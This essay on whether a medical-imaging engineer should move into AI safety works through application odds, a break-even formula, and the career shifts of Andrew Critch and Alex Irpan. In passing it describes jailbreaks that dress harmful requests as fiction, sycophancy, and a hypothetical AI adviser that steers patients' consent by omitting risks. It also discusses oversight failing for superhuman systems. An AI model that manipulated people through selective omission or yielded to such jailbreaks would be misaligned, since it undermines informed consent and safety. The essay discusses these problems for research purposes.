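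Total scores only roughly predicted which applicants were shortlisted. Among applicants in experimental research who reached the mentors, 38% of those with scores in the top tenth were shortlisted, according to MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*. The rate was 19% in the lowest tenth, 30% in the third-lowest and 2% in the fourth-lowest, which doesn't fit MATS's conclusion that low scorers had almost no chance.

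An overall acceptance rate can be far from any applicant's actual chance. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, so the acceptance rate is 3%. If 100 of them are strong candidates with a 25% chance each, they take 25 places on average. The other 900 compete for the remaining five, which gives each of them a chance of about 0.6%.

The average is even less useful to someone who applies to several programmes. If Marta applied to ten and had an independent 3% chance at each, her chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. In the invented example, a strong candidate applying to ten such programmes would have a 94% chance of at least one offer, and a weak one about 5%.

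She may not know which group she belongs to, but she could learn something from rejections. Before applying, she would have a 10% chance of being a strong candidate. After three rejections, that would fall to about 4.5%, and her chance of getting into the next programme would fall from 3% to 1.7%.

### The break-even chance

Whether Marta should try depends on four values besides her chance of success, *p*. Let *S* be the value of a safety post, *V* the value of staying at the firm, *F* the value of what she would do if she tried and failed, and *C* the cost of trying. Trying is better on average when

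*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *C* > *V*.

If *S* is greater than *F*, the break-even chance is

*p*\* = (*V* + *C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

These numbers are made up. They count only her contribution to making advanced AI safer over the next three years, not her salary or the benefit to patients. One point is the value of 15 days of research in her current job. If she stays and does research two days a week, she will do about 300 days, worth 20 points. A safety post would give her two and a half times as many days. If better colleagues and models also made each day twice as valuable, the post would be worth 100 points.

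Suppose she resigns to study and apply full-time, and it takes eight months. In that time she would have done about 70 days of research at the firm, so the cost is about 5 points. If she fails, she finds a similar job with slightly less time for research, worth 15 points. The break-even chance is (20 + 5 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 12%. Changing one number at a time gives quite different answers:

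| Change | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The safety post is worth 200 points | 5% |
| The safety post is worth 40 points | 40% |
| The fallback is as good as staying, at 20 points | 6% |
| The fallback is worth nothing | 25% |
| Staying is worth 40 points | 35% |
| Trying costs 1 point | 7% |
| Trying costs 15 points | 24% |

The value of the post is the hardest to estimate because it depends on who would otherwise get it. If the organisation would have hired somebody who contributed 60 points, Marta would add only 40, and would need a 40% chance of getting the post to justify resigning. If the other person would have contributed 80, Marta would add only 20, and resigning would be a mistake even if she were certain to get the post. These figures understate what Marta would add if the person she displaced found other safety work.

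Hiring data give some idea of which case is likelier. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one organisation said it had 670 applicants for a single post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in a typical round seemed ready to advance immediately. With so many strong candidates, Marta would be unlikely to get such a post, and she might add little if she did, because the runner-up may be nearly as good. She would add much more in a post that had stayed empty for months because the employer couldn't find anyone able to do it without supervision, but to get it she would need enough experience to work unsupervised.

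How much Marta gives up by trying depends heavily on how she tries. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant recorded 22 hours of work on an unsuccessful MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors. That is about three working days, or 0.2 points. If Marta could keep her present job while applying, a rejection would leave her where she is now, and the break-even chance would be 0.2 / (100 − 20), or one in 400. But a fellowship isn't yet a post, and if only half of fellows like her later found a post, she would need twice that chance of admission. She would need a higher chance still once she counted the weeks away from the firm.

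Other applications take far longer. One senior professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of those trying to enter the field no longer felt able to continue. The points also leave out that unpaid or badly paid early work favours people with savings.

Before resigning, Marta should compare it with applying while employed, as well as with staying put. Suppose five applications subtract 1 point and give her a 10% chance of a safety post. The expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 − 1, or 27 points. If she resigned to study full-time for eight months, she would need a 20% chance, twice as high, to do as well, since 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 − 5 is also 27.

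## Two researchers who changed direction, and their reasons

In 2024, two AI researchers published their reasons for changing careers, and they had moved in opposite directions. Andrew Critch, who had worked on AI safety since 2012, was putting most of his time into a health care company. Alex Irpan had spent eight years on robotics at Google and had just joined the safety team at Google DeepMind.

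Critch thought there was about an 85% chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI, yet he was spending most of his week on health care. Irpan put the chance that AI would wreck everything at around 2%, and he had gone into safety full-time. So how worried they were doesn't by itself explain their choice of career.

Both men chose to move and to write about it. Their accounts show that informed people can have serious reasons for either move, and that both moves are possible, but not how often such moves succeed. If 100 people tried to enter safety research and only the five who succeeded wrote about it, a reader would find five success stories and no failures. Irpan had been in his new job for only about a month, so he was describing what he hoped would happen, and Critch had a company to promote.

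### Critch's two routes to extinction

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2029 at 80%. He saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that it would keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines, a process he calls *industrial dehumanization*. Pollution, exhausted resources or war would then kill off humanity, most likely by 2050.

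The 50% is a share of all possible futures. In the 65% of futures where people avoid the early disaster, the chance of the gradual one is 50/65, or about 77%. If *a* is the early risk and *b* is the gradual risk for those who get past it, humanity's chance of survival is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Critch did not do the following calculation, but it uses his figures:

| Change | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
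| None | 15% |
| Early risk falls by a tenth, from 35% to 31.5% | 16% |
| Gradual risk falls by a tenth, from 77% to 69% | 20% |
| Early risk disappears | 23% |
| Gradual risk disappears | 65% |

Cutting the gradual risk by a tenth adds about five percentage points, roughly six times as much as cutting the early risk by a tenth. This helps explain why someone so afraid of losing control of AI might work on something else.

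But the result depends heavily on the 77% figure. If the gradual risk were only 5%, cutting the early risk by a tenth would do about ten times as much good as cutting the gradual risk by a tenth. Critch's evidence for the higher figure is thin. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. He expects a similar share of all people to tolerate the change. But AI developers are an unusual group, and even if a tenth of humanity felt this way, everyone else would have strong reason to stop them.

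### From machine industries to a health care company

The rest of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and a few other industries could one day build and maintain machines without human workers or customers.
2. Some people would let this happen, because of greed, anger at humanity or affection for AI.
3. Making AI obedient would not prevent it, because these people's systems would obey *them*.
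4. Industries that serve people, such as health care, farming and education, have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and could press governments to protect them.
5. Too few of the people who worry about AI are building up those industries.
6. Therefore, more of them should start businesses there.

Step 3 is the most persuasive. A mining company's AI could follow every instruction while the company used it to buy up farmland for data centres, and technical research on obedience wouldn't help the farmers.

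Step 5 is weaker. Critch was writing mainly for effective altruists, people in a movement to do as much good as they can, and he thought they no longer neglected loss of control. But the dedicated safety field employs far fewer people than a large hospital group. One reader suggested that effective altruists might ignore business because so many others already work in it. Critch could answer that hardly anyone runs a clinic in order to keep people in charge of the economy. But if a strong health care industry protects people by being strong, the motives of those who build it shouldn't matter much.

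Critch also argued that products can influence people more than reports can. He thought the release of ChatGPT did far more to make people aware of AGI than everything policy specialists had written. That may be true, but people who tried ChatGPT learned about AI because they were using AI. A patient who gets good advice from a health care start-up learns that AI can be helpful, and may become less inclined to resist handing things over to it.

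He chose health care over farming or teaching partly for practical reasons. Better medicine gives people more years of healthy life, whatever happens later. It is also less likely to frighten a rival country than better weapons, or better schools and entertainment, which can carry propaganda. And he expected to enjoy helping patients even if humanity failed to save itself.

Critch founded his company, HealthcareAgents, with Nick Hay and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. He told a reader that patients could hire the company to gather their medical records in one place, research a question about their health and prepare them for a doctor's appointment. The company would use AI for this without training it on sensitive patient data.

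### What consent could teach about alignment

One of Critch's reasons bears on whether safety knowledge carries over. He thinks health care is a good place to work out what alignment means in practice, because an AI system that looks after patients must also respect their autonomy and informed consent.

Suppose a patient has a slow-growing tumour and would rather avoid an operation that might leave him unable to work. An AI adviser that developers have rewarded for longer patient survival could describe the tumour at length and mention the risks of surgery in half a sentence. He would sign the form, and the hospital would record his consent. To find out whether he had decided for himself, someone would have to ask what he understood, or compare his choice with those of similar patients who had read a balanced account.

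An advanced system that advised a government on a treaty could influence its users in the same way, through what it leaves out. A good way to measure such influence might therefore be useful well outside medicine. OpenAI's experiment with invented health conversations gives this idea some support, since rewarding good behaviour in those conversations also improved a model's behaviour on other subjects.

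Doctors can notice when an adviser leaves out a risk of surgery, but there may be nobody who can check an advanced system's advice in the same way, so success in medicine would be weaker evidence about such a system.

A health care company doesn't produce safety knowledge just by having to deal with consent. Its staff would have to measure how their system affects patients' decisions and publish the results. Patients who don't realise that the system has steered them won't complain or ask for a refund, so the company might do well without studying this effect.

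### Would the plan keep people in charge?

Critch's larger claim, that businesses like his can help preserve human economic power, is separate from the claim about alignment. A start-up could discover and publish an excellent way to protect consent and still go bankrupt, while another could become an enormous business with plenty of influence over governments without learning anything new about alignment.

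Critch described his aim as *regulatory capture* by humanity. The term usually refers to an industry gaining control over its regulators. He wants people as a whole to have that kind of control over government, to keep machines from displacing them. A reader asked how they would keep it without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't. He said people would need to keep some power, and that health care was one place where they still had it, as the final customers.

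This answer is honest but mostly restates the goal. Patients have power over hospitals because they, their employers or their governments can pay. If machines did nearly all paid work, most people would need some other income, such as a share in the profits or a payment from the state. Whoever controlled that income would have the power, and a health care company has no obvious way to decide who that is. Critch gave humanity about a 15% chance and said he wanted to raise it, but he didn't claim that his plan would probably work.

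Another reader worried that industries run by AI would take all the resources and leave none for industries like medicine. Somebody defended Critch by pointing out that he distinguishes industries by whom they serve, not by who runs them, so AI could run a hospital that still existed for people. That clears up a misunderstanding, but the hospital would still have to compete with factories for electricity and materials.

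Several readers found the plan too abstract. One was willing to bet that a flaw would appear as soon as Critch spelled it out, and thought the idea of a balance between industries serving people and industries serving machines was suspiciously general. When someone asked what the company did for a patient, Critch answered clearly that it gathered records and prepared questions. This shows that the service is real, but several steps are missing between a well-prepared patient and an economy that people still control.

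Readers also doubted that there would be time for a gradual extinction, because they thought AI capable of making human workers unnecessary could also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on somebody's orders. Critch agreed about extinctions that end within ten years, but his gradual process could become irreversible in the 2030s and kill the last people in the 2040s. His plan has to work sooner, because he wanted industries that serve people to gain enough from AI by about 2029 to keep up with machines. That leaves a start-up little time to become a political force, unless many other businesses join it.

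One reader also objected to the forecast. Most money and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the reader thought the bottleneck would be getting them to see the danger and agree on a remedy. AI tools for judging evidence might help with that more than a health care company could, and a gradual process would leave time to use them. Forethought makes a similar case for building such tools sooner.

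A later reviewer of the essay had not believed the plan when Critch published it and still didn't. The reviewer thought Critch had explained his own perspective well but had not made a full case, and doubted that he had persuaded anyone to do this work for the right reasons. The reviewer allowed that people might come to worry about these risks in five or ten years. This is one reader's verdict, but the objection about power is strong enough to support it. For now, the claim about consent looks more useful to someone choosing a job, because a company could test it with a few hundred patients.

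### Why Irpan left robotics

Irpan's reasons were more personal. He had been on the robotics team longer than his manager and the two managers before that, and he wanted a change. He had thought about moving three years earlier, but his puzzle team won a competition at MIT and had to write the next one, which took up most of 2022. He found it very interesting to ask how to create agents that choose good actions, and he said he wasn't calculating his expected impact.

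The best argument Irpan heard for staying in robotics came from someone who had decided to stay. That person thought the economy rewards specialists, particularly in research, and that his knowledge of robots gave him an advantage he would lose in general machine learning. Irpan thought this made sense, and it made him hesitate.

He had two answers. One was that other fields would soon have the problems roboticists already had. Roboticists can't avoid the real world, because a program that does well in a simulation still has to move a physical arm. Irpan (2024) had written in *Tragedies of Reality* that as language models came into wider use, their field would have to deal with the messiness of reality, which it had a poor record of doing. A roboticist who had learned to distrust tidy test results could then help.

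Irpan's other reason was that he had always cared more about decision-making software than about hardware. His favourite method was reinforcement learning, partly because it can produce systems that outperform people. Robots were still far from doing that, and his colleagues were getting better results from imitation learning, in which a system copies human demonstrations. Meanwhile, developers were finding new uses for reinforcement learning in language models. Irpan expected useful software agents to arrive before general-purpose robots, and he wanted to work on how those agents reason.

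So he expected part of his experience to carry over, but he didn't claim his findings about robot arms would. He planned to begin with projects that used what he already knew while he learned the rest. Safety research had also come to suit him better. In the early 2010s, much of it was abstract mathematics, which he liked but doubted would matter. By 2024, there were plenty of experiments to run.

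Irpan's view of the danger combines two arguments that people often set against each other. He starts with failures that any engineer knows, such as a system optimising a proxy objective or meeting a case that nobody tested. People deal with these today by paying close attention to what a model does. Irpan doubted that this would still work for systems that outperform their judges or produce millions of items a second. If he is right, Marta already understands the problem, but her usual way of solving it may fail.

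Irpan reached his 2% estimate by going through a list of questions, such as how likely transformative AI was by a certain date and whether it would have goals, seek power and succeed. Multiplying made-up answers of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20% would give 2%. Doubling any one answer would double the result, so such an estimate is very rough. Irpan thought a 2% risk was enough to justify working on the problem.

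### Which problems markets solve

Irpan used to think that the best way to help alignment was to get AI products to customers while the stakes were low, so that developers could learn from mistakes that did little harm. ChatGPT made this happen. He thought it had helped, since a company has to make its models follow people's wishes well enough that customers will pay for the models. But he had hoped to see more safety research by then.

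He concluded that markets are good at solving the alignment problems that stand in the way of profit, and also at finding profitable products that don't require solving the harder ones. For example, Marta's firm has a strong reason to fix its software if it keeps missing obvious tumours, because hospitals would stop buying it. But they would probably keep buying it if nobody could explain why it worked, as long as the results were good.

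Critch's plan has this problem too, because it depends on businesses wanting to protect the people they serve. A health care company wants its patients to live, but it might also want to replace its nurses with cheaper machines. It could then lobby against laws requiring human involvement, which Critch hopes such companies will support. An owner who shares his aims might refuse, but would then have to compete with owners who don't.

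Neither man thought ordinary business would take care of AI risk by itself. Critch wanted people with the right motives to own more of that business, while Irpan wanted to do the research that customers weren't paying for.

### Irpan's work since the move

Irpan knew that critics accuse people of attaching the word "safety" to work that doesn't make anything safer. He thought you could judge this only by what a person did afterwards. About fifteen months after his move, he was joint first author of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025), which presents a way to make models less easily swayed by irrelevant parts of a request.

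The method deals with two faults. In sycophancy, a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. In a jailbreak, a user gets a harmful answer by dressing up the request, for instance as a piece of fiction. In both cases the model often responds well to the plain version, so it can supply its own correct answers:

1. Researchers take a plain question, such as a sum with two possible answers.
2. They make a second version in which the user says he prefers the wrong answer.
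3. They train the model to treat the second version as it treats the plain one.

Irpan and colleagues compared two ways of carrying out the last step. One, which other researchers had invented, trains the model to write the same response to both versions. Their own method trains it to have similar internal activity while it reads them. Let *h* be the activity at a given layer of the model and a given position in the text. Training reduces the average of

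‖*h*(altered question) − *h*₀(plain question)‖²,

where *h*₀ is the activity before training began. The average covers every layer, but only the final stretch of text that both versions share.

Before training anything, they tested the idea by copying the activity from the plain question into a small model while it read the altered one. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Both training methods made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic, but the older one was better at preventing jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares the new method with three other consistency methods.

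Part of the idea came from computer vision, where researchers had trained networks to respond similarly to an image and a rotated copy of it. Marta may well have done something like this with X-rays. The method carried over from images to the safety of language models, but this doesn't show that Irpan's years with robots helped him. He could have learned about it from papers, or his co-authors may have suggested it.

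Outsiders could have done much of the research, since the team tested four open-weight models as well as Gemini. But only a lab could test the method on its own commercial model and then put it into the product.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have moved closer to products since then. Rohin Shah, one of Irpan's co-authors, and a colleague described the change in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Their team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because these seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think progress on current models has a good chance of helping with systems that could greatly speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough. Part of the team therefore works closely with the people who build Gemini.

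A dedicated safety team now does some work that looks like applied engineering, but it chose an application very close to advanced AI. Its reasoning doesn't suggest that progress on an X-ray classifier would carry over equally well.

### What both men have said since

In March 2026, Irpan signed a legal brief by OpenAI and Google employees in support of Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on military uses of its models, and the US Department of War had declared it a supply-chain risk. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) said he signed in a personal capacity and had considered the possible damage to his career, though he didn't expect much. He generally likes to build career capital, but saw no point in having it if he never used it for things he believed in. A lab employee can use career capital this way without changing jobs.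 Marta could sign a public letter too, but she wouldn't be doing so as an employee of a rival to the company she was defending.

In 2024 Irpan had said that his move might not be permanent and that he would reconsider if progress in AI collapsed, which it did not. In *Eleven Years* (August 2026), Irpan wrote that AI kept doing more worrying things and that nobody seemed to have model misbehaviour under control. He found it odd that some people who make models more capable also doubt that the technology should exist. He could see why such a person might want to run a lab, but not how that reasoning applied to one of its thousands of engineers. Still, he thought it better to work on the problem himself than to try to persuade others to.

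Critch never left safety work entirely. In 2024 he spent 1 to 1.5 days a week on the control problem, through writing, advocacy and support for charitable funding. His profile on the forum LessWrong lists him as chief executive of Encultured AI and a part-time researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. *Andrew Critch*, a directory entry on The Org, also lists him as leading HealthcareAgents since January 2024.

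Critch's later essays are mostly about AI and ethics. In December 2024 he published a passage cut from an early draft of *ARCHES*, his work on existential safety with Krueger, and in February 2026 he wrote at length about shared morality. In March 2026, he argued in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* that some campaigners were making people into enemies while trying to warn them about AI, and that this could lead to conflict and then catastrophe. That fits his earlier interest in how people treat one another as AI develops. But an engineer can't learn from the essay whether a health care company can do what he hoped. That would take evidence such as a published study of patients' consent or a law that the company had helped to pass.

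### How far their examples apply to Marta

Marta's X-ray firm already belongs to the part of the economy that Critch wants to strengthen. If his larger claim is right, she is helping by doing her job well, and so are nurses, farmers and teachers. That could comfort her, but it hardly helps her choose between jobs. To follow his narrower claim, she would have to find a question about consent in her own work, such as whether radiologists still make up their own minds after the software has marked a scan. In 2018 Critch objected to people describing distantly related research as safety work, so she would also need to explain how a safety team could use the answer.

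Irpan's decision looks more like Marta's, but he had an easier route. He moved between teams at the same company and believed he would be all right if the new job went badly. He probably gave up little by trying, and his fallback was probably nearly as good as staying, so the break-even formula for seeking a safety post puts the chance of success he needed close to zero. Marta would have to persuade an outside employer to hire her, perhaps after months of applications.

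She could prepare the way Irpan did. He had followed safety research for years before he moved into it, and he looked for first projects that used what he already knew. She might also find a collaborator before she finds a job, since Shah and Farquhar say their team has advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years.

One of Irpan's remarks could support staying. He thought that once language models could do routine office work, the valuable work would belong to people with deep knowledge of a field, who could judge the quality of a model's training data and answers. He took this as a reason to switch early, because he would need years to become an expert again. But Marta is already an expert in how X-ray software goes wrong. If a safety team needed someone to judge a model's medical answers, it might want her for the knowledge she was afraid she would have to leave behind.
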